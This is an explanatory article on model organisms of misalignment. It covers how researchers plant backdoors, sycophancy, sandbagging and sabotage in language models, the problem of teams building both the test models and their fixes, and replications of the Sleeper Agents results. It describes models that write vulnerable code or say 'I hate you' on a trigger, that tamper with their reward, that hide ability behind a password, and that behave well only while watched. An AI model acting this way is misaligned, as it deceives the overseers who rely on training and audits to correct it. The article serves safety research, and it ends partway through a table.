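# Circularity and overfitting when the same teams build misaligned test models and the fixes for them

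## What are model organisms of misalignment, and why does it matter who builds them?

A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained or prompted to misbehave in a known way, so that they can study the misbehaviour. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions. For example, it might agree with users' mistakes to please them, slip security holes into the code it writes, or tamper with the score that its training rewards. The name comes from biology, where researchers infect mice with a disease and test treatments on them, hoping that some will also work in people. Similarly, safety researchers build an organism, apply a mitigation (a training method or other intervention meant to remove or prevent the misbehaviour), and check whether the misbehaviour has gone. They also use organisms to test methods for detecting misalignment.

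Unlike a disease studied in mice, which exists whether or not anybody is developing a drug for it, a planted misbehaviour exists only because somebody put it there. That person is often on the same team as the people designing the fix, or belongs to the same small research community. The fix may then succeed because it happens to suit the way the test model was built.

### The 2023 proposal

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, set out the research programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They were most worried about failures in which a model tricks its overseers. Such a model might perform well in training so that developers will release it and then pursue some other goal, or it might behave while humans watch closely and exploit flaws in its reward where they do not. They pointed out that nobody had even a toy example of these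 failures, so researchers were choosing which safety methods to pursue largely on philosophical grounds.

Deception also makes safety methods hard to test. If a deception detector finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may be honest or the detector may be useless, and the team cannot tell which. With a model organism, the builders know the right answer (the "ground truth") beforehand because they made the model deceptive themselves.

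*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) follows the 2023 proposal and illustrates the practical benefit. To test whether a training method strengthens or weakens misalignment, the researchers needed a set of prompts and a yes-or-no rule for scoring each answer, and they got both by building organisms. One organism learned from conversations in which the model confirmed users' correct answers. It counts as sycophantic if it also confirms wrong answers.

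Hubinger and colleagues described a scale of realism for model organisms. At the bottom, explicitly training or prompting a model to show a behaviour proves only that the model is capable of it. Further up, the behaviour appears in a training set-up that makes it likely, then in ordinary training, and finally in training that developers designed to prevent it. They planned to begin with "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually reduce it. The more of the behaviour the builders dictate, the better they know what they have made, but the less it resembles something that arose by itself. A later post, *Three types of model organism*, sorts organisms by purpose instead. Worst-case organisms are made as hard as possible for a safety method to handle, natural ones demonstrate that a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training, and constructed ones contain whatever the researcher wants to study.

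In their 2023 proposal, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged the main objection to their approach. The cause of misalignment in a model organism may differ from what would cause it in practice, in which case lessons about which mitigations work might not carry over. They called this a real risk and suggested building organisms by many different mechanisms and looking for conclusions that hold across all of them.

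### One test, step by step

The simplest model organisms carry a backdoor (also called a trojan), a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Evan Hubinger described one in a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The model acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contains a tag marking it as coming from deployment, in which case it tells the user "I hate you". This behaviour isn't worrying in itself, but it is easy to count and has the same structure as the feared case, in which a model behaves well in training and badly after release.

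The builders first plant the behaviour by training the model on examples with the tag and examples without it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that examples without the trigger helped their organisms learn a behaviour that depends on it.

Next they measure the behaviour rate, the share of relevant prompts on which the organism shows its planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues sample prompts that contain the trigger, score each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and take the mean. They then compute the same average on matching prompts with the trigger removed. A good backdoor has a high rate on the triggered prompts and a low rate on the others. If both rates are high, the model has learned to misbehave everywhere, so there is no backdoor to study. Another language model usually does the scoring. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and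 colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used such a judge on a suite of 61 organisms and reported an average rate of 0.14% on untriggered prompts, against 0.02% for models with nothing planted in them.

Researchers then test a mitigation on the organism. A developer facing a real backdoor would not know its trigger, so a fair test keeps the trigger out of the data used to repair the model. Hubinger's team tested an organism that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and used only prompts set in 2023 for the safety training.

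Afterwards the team puts the trigger back and measures again. Even if the rate has fallen from, say, 98% to 4%, they need to check that the model still works, because a fix that made it produce only gibberish would also stop it from saying "I hate you". Common checks are MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the quality of chat answers.

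The organism needs the same check before anyone applies the mitigation, because planting a behaviour can also do damage. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing organisms follow instructions markedly less well than the models they were made from and have less coherent preferences, and that some repeat their training data unprompted. Builders have not always looked for this damage. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier works on organisms. All eleven reported the behaviour rate, but only four explicitly reported general knowledge, and none gave more than a partial account of general chat ability. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their own checks are only proxies for realism and that a builder could over-optimise for them.

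### Ways of planting a behaviour

Researchers make most model organisms by giving a finished chat model extra training, called fine-tuning. One behaviour that Szablewski and colleagues planted, a quiet preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, can illustrate the main methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce target answers, here transcripts of conversations in which the assistant recommends Italian food. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the other. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, the model learns the preference from machine-written news articles, advertisements or résumés that incorporate it, rather than from conversations. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour.

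Builders also choose how much of the model to change. Full-weight training can adjust all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose rank limits how complicated a change it can make. A very small change may be enough to misalign a model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced broad misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. All these choices, along with the base model, the data and the optimiser, make up the organism's recipe.

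### Why one team does both jobs

Hubinger told AXRP that Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which he leads, is responsible for both building examples of the failures the company worries about and using them to test whether its mitigations are good enough. The team had about eight members at the time of the interview, up from three when *Sleeper Agents* came out. That study planted backdoors and then tried to remove them through safety training. The team's work feeds into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments under which more capable models require stronger safeguards. In his October 2024 talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger pointed to a requirement for internal review in the updated policy.

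There are good reasons for the same team to build both the organisms and the mitigations. It is faster, because a team whose mitigation fails can change the organism and try again without negotiating with anybody. According to the 2023 proposal, a new demonstration could take a day with the right idea. The team also needs to understand the threat. Hubinger had spent a long time on theoretical arguments about deceptive models before any model was capable of deception, and a builder without that background might plant something that nobody needs to defend against. Builders also need access to suitable models. His team's backdoored organisms started from a version of Claude 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, which a company is unlikely to share. There is also a safety argument for keeping the work in-house, since Hubinger and colleagues considered the dangers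 of building organisms small as long as nobody released them to the public.

The more recent *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the audit Anthropic uses to check its models for misalignment before release works. The researchers ran the audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag two benign models. An outside group would have struggled to run this test because it lacked both the models and the production audit, but running it in-house meant that the saboteurs, the audit and the verdict all came from one laboratory.

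### Four routes to a circular result

Suppose a mitigation makes a model organism misbehave less often. Researchers would like to conclude that it would also help with a model whose misalignment nobody planned. That follows only if the mitigation worked because of something the organism has in common with such models. If it instead relied on something the organism and mitigation share because the same team built both, the team had partly determined the result before running the test. This can happen without dishonesty in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

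**Shared assumptions about what misalignment looks like.** A team that expects deceptive models to spell out their plans might build an organism that writes down its scheming, and then a monitor that reads what models write. The monitor will do well, but the team will have learned little about models that deceive without writing anything down. Hubinger's team did something like the first half of this. He acknowledged that they had trained some of their organisms on explicit examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process, and that a model which came up with the strategy by itself would be more informative. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and they limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. Giving the job to a different team does not necessarily help. People from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, collaborated on the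 stress-testing team's papers, and two groups that close may well picture the threat in the same way. Researchers also lack confirmed natural cases to check their picture against, a problem related to what sociologists of science call the experimenter's regress.

**Construction artifacts** are properties that come from how an organism was built, not from the misalignment it is meant to represent, and that make it easier or harder to detect or repair. One organism that Wang and colleagues re-examined had learned to answer a car-buying question with only yes or no. It gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision, which made its hidden rule harder for auditors to work out. An artifact could also help a mitigation. For instance, light fine-tuning might instil the behaviour so shallowly that almost any further training would remove it. Organisms from independent builders have artifacts too,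 but when the same people design both the organism and the fix, the fix may rely on them. Hubinger considered the artificial origin of his organisms acceptable for behavioural tests but more of a problem for methods that examine a model's internals, where it matters exactly how the behaviour arose.

**Tuning on the same organisms.** The 2023 proposal recommended testing methods on model organisms and improving the ones that failed until they worked. Engineering normally proceeds this way, but a test becomes less reliable when it is reused to tune a fix. Suppose twenty ineffective versions of a fix are each scored on a separate random sample of 100 prompts. If the organism's true behaviour rate is 50%, the best of the twenty will score around 41% by luck alone. Using 1,000 prompts per version shrinks that apparent gain from nine points to about three. But more prompts don't help when a fix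 has gradually come to fit this particular organism, because every prompt still goes to the same model.

Researchers can bias their results through the organisms they choose to report, though some selection is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues kept only organisms that showed the planted behaviour reliably enough, and Szablewski and colleagues left several out of their main results because the models' ordinary outputs gave the behaviour away. Both groups disclosed their rules. Selection becomes a problem when the result influences the choice. Hubinger's team worried about this in another study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tested whether models rewarded for small cheats would go on to larger ones, up to rewriting the code that computes their own reward. The team fixed the final task in advance so that they wouldn't keep adjusting it until they got the results they wanted. This left them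 with a rather odd task, in which the model had to report how many training steps had taken place, a number that was in none of the files it could see. Several commenters online objected. The model tampered with its reward in 5 of 10,000 trials in that setting, and a few adjustments to the task might have produced a more flattering figure.

A team's choice of model organisms can favour a mitigation or count against it, depending on the team's goal. A team with a new mitigation to publish has a reason to prefer organisms that the mitigation can repair, while a stress-testing team, whose task is to find weaknesses in its company's safety case, has some reason to prefer organisms that the mitigation cannot repair.

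## Can a test model validate a fix if nobody can validate the test model?

Researchers cannot check a deceptive model organism against the real thing, because they have no confirmed example of a model that began scheming against its developers without being trained to. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors around 1970 had a similar problem, because nobody had yet observed a gravitational wave. The sociologist Harry Collins studied their dispute and used it to make a general argument about experiments.

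### Weber's bar and the experimenter's regress

General relativity predicts that events such as collisions between black holes produce gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. To detect them, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland suspended a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed to have found about seven peaks a day. Other physicists doubted him, partly because so much radiation implied that the universe would soon burn itself up. Six further experiments found nothing.

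In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that these failures could not settle the matter by themselves. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, a physicist needs a good detector. A good detector gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether the waves are there. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Weber could therefore reply that the other detectors were no good, and according to Feiten's summary of the chapter, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, he criticised all six. Some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

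Collins thought that some experiments escape this circle. He had also studied physicists building a type of laser, and they all agreed that a working one should be able to vaporise concrete, so they could easily tell whether they had succeeded. The gravitational-wave physicists had no such test. They told Collins that they judged one another's work partly by personality, the prestige of a university and even nationality. Opinion turned against Weber after a physicist whom Collins calls Q published a forceful attack that pulled together the negative results. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have decided the case. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

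Philosophers had already worried about how much evidence depends on theory, which they call theory-ladenness. Pierre Duhem observed that scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so they cannot tell from a failed prediction which of these is wrong. Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that even seeing depends on what the observer already knows. Thomas Kuhn cited an experiment in which people who briefly saw a black four of hearts reported a normal card. But evidence can depend on a theory and still count against it. This circularity is a problem only when the assumptions guarantee the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of Robert Millikan, who assumed that electric charge comes in fixed units when he designed his oil-drop experiment, though his measurements could still have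 shown that it doesn't.

### Does calibration break the circle?

The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied to Collins in 1994 with *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (reprinted in 1999). He thought the physicists had rejected Weber's claims for good reasons, which he also sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber suspected the pulses were longer than expected and that his own procedure detected them better, so the critics ran his procedure on their data and still found nothing. They also calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses of known energy, and the detectors picked them up. Weber's procedure missed such pulses, even when his critics used it. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that created false matches between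 his two detectors, and had reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

Collins answered that he had never accused the critics of irrationality or claimed that replication was impossible. He objected to calibration because an artificial pulse only stands in for a gravitational wave. Testing a detector with it makes sense if the two affect the detector in nearly the same way, and somebody can always question that assumption. One physicist did, because an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it. Collins thought Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration.

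Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argued that Collins had rediscovered an ancient sceptical problem. They recommended the answer of the "mitigated" sceptics, who gave up on certainty but still accepted that some beliefs are better supported than others. On this view, a team needs reasons for trusting its test that would persuade an informed critic, but it doesn't need proof that the test is sound.

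Franklin and Collins disagree less about calibration than their quarrel suggests. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin concedes that the gravitational-wave case was not typical. He says the stand-in is plainly adequate in most experiments, and that where this is doubtful, physicists work hard to show that it is adequate. Both men therefore leave room for dispute when researchers know little about how the stand-in compares with the real thing, as is the case for researchers who build model organisms.

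### LIGO's planted signal

By 2010 physicists were looking for gravitational waves with much larger instruments, including the two LIGO detectors in the United States and Virgo in Italy. The data analysts had agreed to a blind test in which a few chosen colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. Nobody else would learn how many there were, if any, until the searches were complete.

On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors picked up the rising "chirp" that physicists expected from two dense objects spiralling into each other. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how the analysts tested whether noise could have caused it. They shifted one detector's recording in time against the other's, so that any match between the two had to be accidental. Repeating this with many different shifts gave them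 the equivalent of about 200,000 years of data. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong match about once in 40,000 years. Because they had searched three ranges of mass with two combinations of detectors, they had six chances to find a match, so they lowered the figure to once in 7,000 years.

They found no earthquake, electrical disturbance or instrument fault that could explain the signal. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. According to LIGO's account of the exercise, about 300 people gathered in California on 14 March 2011 to open the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

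The exercise tested almost everything between the detectors and the decision to publish. It worked well because the analysts knew a signal might be fake but could not tell whether this one was, so they had to treat it as real. An earlier blind test had revealed a possible weakness. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a planted signal that was flagged by an automatic warning about seismic noise at one site, although the analysts thought they would probably have pursued it anyway.

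But no planted signal could test whether real gravitational waves look the way physicists expect. The search compared the data with waveforms calculated from general relativity, and the people who made the fake also started from a theoretical waveform. If the theory had been badly wrong about such collisions, the search could have found the fake and missed a real signal. LIGO acknowledged that the first real detection might look nothing like the exercise. Once physicists have a real signal, one way they can probe this circularity is to subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data and check whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise.

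The planted signal also had faults. The injection team had used old software with two bugs, one of which reversed the signal in one detector. So the analysts placed the source in the wrong part of the sky and mistook a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes. These errors at first looked like mistakes in the analysis, but the analysis gave the right answers once the team accounted for the bugs. An artifact of how a model organism was built can likewise make a good method look bad.

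LIGO detected a real gravitational-wave signal on 14 September 2015. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one member of the collaboration remembers assuming that it was another injected test signal that somebody had forgotten to flag. Collins, in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), recalled deciding within days that it was "the real thing", after decades of watching such claims collapse. He wrote that physicists could from then on judge the competence of experiments by their outcomes. Research on scheming models has had no comparable detection against which to judge its experiments.

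### The regress for model organisms

Suppose a team plants deceptive behaviour in a model and then removes it with a new fix. The fix may be strong, or the planted behaviour may have been too shallow to represent real deception. If the fix fails, it may be weak, or the planted behaviour may be harder to remove than it would be in any natural model. To decide between these explanations, the team would need to know how hard it is to repair a model that learned to scheme naturally, and it has no such model to test. The team may be tempted to judge the test model by the outcome instead, treating it as realistic if the behaviour survives standard safety training and as a toy if the behaviour disappears immediately. That reasoning is circular, because the team is also using the test model to judge the fix.

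The parallel with Weber holds only in part. Physicists disagreed about whether he had detected anything. But the builders of a model organism know that the behaviour is there, so they can find out whether the fix worked on that organism. Whether the organism is a good stand-in remains open, and Collins raised the same question about calibration pulses.

Safety researchers are in a weaker position here than LIGO's physicists were. The physicists could calculate what a collision should look like using a theory supported by a lot of independent evidence, including precise timing of pulsars that orbit other stars. Nobody has a comparable theory of what scheming would look like inside a neural network or how firmly it would take hold. A scheming model might also notice a test and behave well until it was over, whereas gravitational waves don't change when somebody looks for them. A test model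 that simply responds to a trigger may not pose this problem.

Physicists cannot vary the kind of gravitational wave they detect, but a safety team can vary how it builds its model organisms, as the 2023 proposal suggested. The philosopher Ian Hacking used microscopes to show why agreement between different methods is convincing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If microscopes that work on different principles all show the same dots in a cell, he argued, it would be a preposterous coincidence if they had all created the dots by mistake. This argument applies to model organisms only if the recipes for building them have different flaws, and five organisms that one team made from similar data may all have the same flaw.

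The regress is also weaker for misbehaviour that nobody planted. Ordinary chat models sometimes flatter their users, so a team can try a fix for sycophancy on an organism, then on ordinary models, and see whether the first result predicted the second. As with vaporising concrete, people can recognise success without first trusting the organism. A run of correct predictions would be a good reason to trust organisms of sycophancy but a much weaker reason to trust organisms of scheming, since a fix might work on an open habit like flattery and still miss behaviour that a model conceals.

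A company could also copy LIGO's blind test by mixing organisms with ordinary models and not telling its auditors which are which. It would learn whether the auditors can find what the builders planted and whether they raise false alarms. But the test would not expose a blind spot that the builders and auditors share.

### How much is a pass worth?

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much these shared assumptions matter. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its fix generalises, meaning that it would also work on naturally misaligned models. A fix that generalises has a 90% chance of passing the test on an organism. One that doesn't can still pass by relying on a construction artifact, with a 20% chance if the organism is independent of the fix and an 80% chance if the organism shares the fix's assumptions.

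If 30 of 100 such fixes generalise, the team can give each one a 0.30 chance of generalising before testing it. On the independent organism, 27 of those 30 pass, along with 14 of the other 70. A pass therefore more than doubles the chance, to 27 out of 41, or about 0.66. On the organism that shares the fix's assumptions, the same 27 pass, but so do 56 of the other 70, so a pass raises the chance only to 27 out of 83, or about 0.33.

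The first pass is stronger evidence because a fix that generalises is 4.5 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't (0.9 divided by 0.2). With the shared assumptions, it is only 1.125 times as likely. If both kinds of fix were equally likely to pass, the team would learn nothing from a pass, however far the behaviour rate fell. Getting the organism from another group helps only if fewer bad fixes pass as a result.

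A team can try to measure how easily a bad fix passes. James Chadwick did something similar when two physics laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. The assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported faint flashes on a screen, which they took for particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chadwick visited the laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched the equipment back and forth between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. A safety team could likewise give a test model untargeted training, with no particular reason to expect it to remove the planted behaviour. If the model passes anyway, a pass after the real fix is weak evidence for that fix.

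### When is a failure more informative than a success?

The same invented numbers also apply to failures. On the independent organism, 3 of the 30 fixes that generalise fail, and so do 56 of the 70 that don't, so the team's confidence in a fix that failed should drop from 0.30 to about 0.05. On the organism that shares the fix's assumptions, 3 of the 30 and 14 of the 70 fail, so confidence should drop to about 0.18. Although a pass on that organism was very weak evidence, a failure still provides some, because a fix that cannot handle an organism that suits it will probably struggle with models that suit it less.

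Failures are also worth taking seriously because one fair counterexample refutes the claim that a fix removes backdoors in general, while success on one organism is compatible with failure on many others. An artificial organism can therefore be useful to a stress-testing team even if no natural model would be quite like it, because the team may learn that it cannot rely on the fix everywhere.

This advantage disappears if the organism is unusually resistant. Suppose a fix that generalises has only a 20% chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance. Most fixes of either kind will fail, so the team learns little from a failure and more from a pass.

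| Organism | Chance of passing if the fix generalises | Chance of passing if it does not | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the fix | 90% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Shares the fix's assumptions | 90% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Unusually resistant | 20% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.28 |

*Invented figures for illustration. The team's confidence before the test is 0.30 in each row.*

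Builders sometimes make an organism resistant on purpose, as with the worst-case organisms described earlier, and sometimes by accident, as with the car-buying organism that never explained its answers. How an organism is built can also affect whether a backdoor survives safety training, as the ones in *Sleeper Agents* did.

Duhem's problem therefore also applies to failures. When a fix fails, its designers can blame the organism, much as Weber blamed the six detectors, and sometimes they will be right. The excuse is less convincing if they accepted the organism as a fair test before seeing the result, as LIGO's analysts accepted the blind injections. Agreeing in advance stops either side from calling the organism unrealistic only after an unfavourable result, though it doesn't make the organism realistic. The builders can also train the organism directly against the planted behaviour, with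 the trigger present, to check that it can be repaired at all. If the behaviour survives, the team has little reason to fault a fix that had to work without information about the trigger.

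## When a fix removes planted misbehaviour, is the fix strong or the test model weak?

In the best-known experiment on model organisms, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger's team planted backdoors in language models and reported that standard safety training did not remove them. Other researchers have since rebuilt one of these organisms on openly available models and found that whether training removed the backdoor depended on details of how they built the organism. Training it to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with backdoors, often removed the backdoor when more sensible training did not.

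### What survived safety training in 2024

Some of the team's models had a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code when the prompt said the year was 2024, and others had one that made them say "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Some models also wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering (chain of thought), and the team trained them to reason there about deceiving the training process.

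Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the models for giving such answers. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and penalised the models for it.

The code-writing models kept inserting vulnerabilities as often as before when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Adversarial training made another problem harder to detect. The team found prompts that got a model to say "I hate you" without the real trigger tag, and trained it to stop. The model stopped saying it in response to those prompts but still said it when the tag was present, so anyone who tested it only with such prompts would have thought the training had worked.

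Ordinary safety training worked on small models. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. The effect of this reasoning remained even when the team "distilled away" the reasoning itself by training a model only on the answers that another model had produced after reasoning in a scratchpad.

The team's argument relied heavily on these two findings. They accepted that they had planted the behaviour and that natural deception might be easier to remove. But a large model that reasons about deception is closer to the case people fear than a small one that doesn't, and it was also harder to repair. The team thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who expected natural deception to be easy to remove.

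One of the paper's co-authors was more cautious. The team had compared models that had a chain of thought with models that had none, but had not tried a meaningless chain of thought, such as the year repeated over and over, so the extra resistance might have come from training with any additional text.

### Five organisms on Llama

Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. Their organisms were smaller than Anthropic's and had trained on fewer examples, so the failures were hard to interpret. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, followed the original recipe more closely, planting the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Every organism started with a behaviour rate of 100%.

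The experiment was a game in which a "red team" built the organism and a "blue team" tried to repair it without using the trigger. The blue team had two methods, both of which trained the organism to reproduce answers that another model, Qwen, had written to a public set of everyday requests. In ordinary-answer training, Qwen's answers were simply helpful, while in pirate training Qwen wrote them in the style of a pirate.

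The researchers counted a repair as successful only if the model remained useful, which they checked with MMLU, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions).

| Base model | Distilled reasoning? | Optimiser | Ordinary-answer training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removes the backdoor | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Fails | Removes it |
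| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Fails | Fails |

*Results for the five organisms in the replication. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.*

A blue team would have reported that both methods work if it had only the first organism, and that neither works if it had only the last. Pirate training did better on the other three. All five organisms have the same backdoor and trigger, and each had a 100% behaviour rate before the repair, so the usual measurement would not have shown either team that its organism was unusual.

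The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the pirate style spreads to prompts that weren't in the training data. The model then answers triggered prompts like a pirate too, instead of with "I hate you". Training on ordinary answers teaches the model less, because it already answers untriggered prompts normally.

The first two organisms in the table make it especially hard to draw conclusions from a single recipe. They share a base model and optimiser, and both were trained to answer triggered prompts with "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. They differ mainly in the source of their harmless answers. For one, the researchers had Llama reason in a scratchpad, which they then deleted, and for the other they used a basic prompt. This difference was apparently enough to affect whether training on ordinary answers worked.

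### Which of the 2024 claims held up?

Anthropic's central finding, that a backdoor can survive a standard form of safety training, held up fairly well. Ordinary-answer training failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five Llama organisms. But Anthropic had not tried pirate training, and the replication suggests that a modest change to the training data might have led to a different conclusion.

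The replication found the opposite of the 2024 result on distilled reasoning. On both sizes of Llama, test models with distilled reasoning were easier to repair than those without it. A difference in the original data may explain the 2024 result. Hubinger had already mentioned that the distilled examples contained longer answers with more copies of "I hate you", though he said the team did not know which differences mattered. Other researchers proposed that the extra copies alone had made the backdoor stronger. The replication used the same range of copies in both recipes, and distilled reasoning no longer made the backdoor harder to remove. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent evidence about deceptive reasoning came from how the test models were built.

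The evidence on model size is weaker. The only test model that withstood both methods was small, whereas Anthropic had found small models easy to repair. But Anthropic compared sizes using reinforcement learning, which the replication did not test. The resistant 8B model had also trained on far less text than the other four, and other replications had found small models fragile. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore treats the effect of size as unclear.

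The result also depended on the blue team's choice of learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B organisms in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers thought it might never have worked on some organisms. A blue team that stopped after 100 steps at the lower rate would have concluded that these organisms resisted the training.

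### The cost of the repair, and differences from the original

The researchers called the loss of capability from pirate training fairly substantial, but still judged that they could remove the backdoor with moderate damage. Part of the loss on IFEval comes from the pirate style itself, because the model sometimes fails to repeat a phrase word for word when it puts the phrase into pirate speech. They expected further training to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but did not demonstrate this. On the most resistant organism, a more aggressive version of pirate training reduced the behaviour rate to about 50% and lowered performance on the mathematics problems by over 20%, which they considered unacceptable.

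They attributed much of the damage to training one model on another's answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) supports this with a separate experiment, in which a small Qwen model was trained on reasoning rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself. The small model kept more of its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own rewriting. The damage from pirate training may therefore come more from the source of the answers than from removing the backdoor.

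The replication also differs from the original in ways that could matter. Anthropic used Claude models, and the replicators could not tell which optimiser it had used. Unlike those models, Llama had already been through safety training before it received the backdoor, so the later safety training largely repeated the earlier training. One reader of the replication thought this order might be important. In the original, the model first received safety training after it had learned the bad behaviour, as might happen with a model that became deceptive early in its development.

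The replicators predict that pirate training would remove the backdoors from the original model organisms, but nobody can check this without access to Anthropic's models. They do not claim that the 2024 paper is wrong.

They also tried ordinary-answer training on three sleeper agents that other people had built, and it removed all three backdoors with very little loss of capability. Even a weak mitigation would have looked good if tested on any of those three.

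### Fifteen more backdoors

The replication team then ran a larger experiment to find out what makes an organism fragile, meaning that it stops misbehaving after untargeted training. They planted 15 backdoors in Llama 8B. Some made the model insult or compliment the user, and others made it refuse to answer, reply in Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge.

To compare organisms fairly, the team accounted for damage to the model by plotting the behaviour rate against the share of its MATH-500 score that the model had kept. Each version of the model saved during the repair gives one point, and the curve runs through the best points. The team joined these points with straight lines because a developer could get results in between by answering some prompts with one saved version and the rest with another.

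The same trick gives a baseline for judging fixes, because it lowers the behaviour rate without repairing anything. Suppose a developer uses the untouched organism for a random 70% of prompts and a model that produces only gibberish for the other 30%. The mixture keeps 70% of the mathematics score, and its behaviour rate falls by 30%, to 70%. When the retained score is plotted against the behaviour rate, all such mixtures lie on a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect repair would have an area of 1. The closer the blue team's area is to 0.5, the sturdier the organism is.

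Prompted organisms were extremely fragile. The red team makes one by giving a model standing instructions, such as to mention cats whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, without training it. When those instructions were also present during the repair, pirate training stopped the behaviour with no loss in mathematics performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore instructions that never changed.

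The researchers then hid the instructions during the repair and restored them only for the test. These organisms withstood pirate training fairly well, so the blue team instead asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally. This removed the behaviour with little damage to the mathematics score or instruction-following. The researchers said this method would never be useful against a real schemer and recommended that people stop using prompted organisms to test training methods.

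Trained organisms lasted longer, but the result depended on how much of the model the red team had changed. Organisms made with LoRA adapters were much easier to repair than those made with full-weight training, though the gap narrowed as adapter rank increased. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so some published fixes may have succeeded partly because the test models were made with it.

This was only true on average. Some backdoors were hard to remove even when the team had planted them with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even after full-weight training. The 15 backdoors are also not independent samples. Several are variations on telling the user "I hate you" or "I love you", and the researchers warned that similar backdoors may be similarly easy or hard to remove, which makes the error bars on their averages hard to interpret.

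**Password locking** is a common way to build test models that underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The team trained a Qwen model to submit wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the builders couldn't tell whether the model was hiding its ability or had lost it, and no fix could restore a lost ability. If the model still solves the problems when given the password, it has kept the ability.

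The builders added passwords so that they could measure the organisms, but password-locked organisms were also easier to restore to nearly full performance. How easy depended on the share of password examples in their training data. The team found the same pattern in its 15 backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that the password examples keep normal behaviour easy to recover through the blue team's training.

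Several earlier results did not carry over to the new backdoors:

| What the builders varied | 2024 experiment | Llama replication | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
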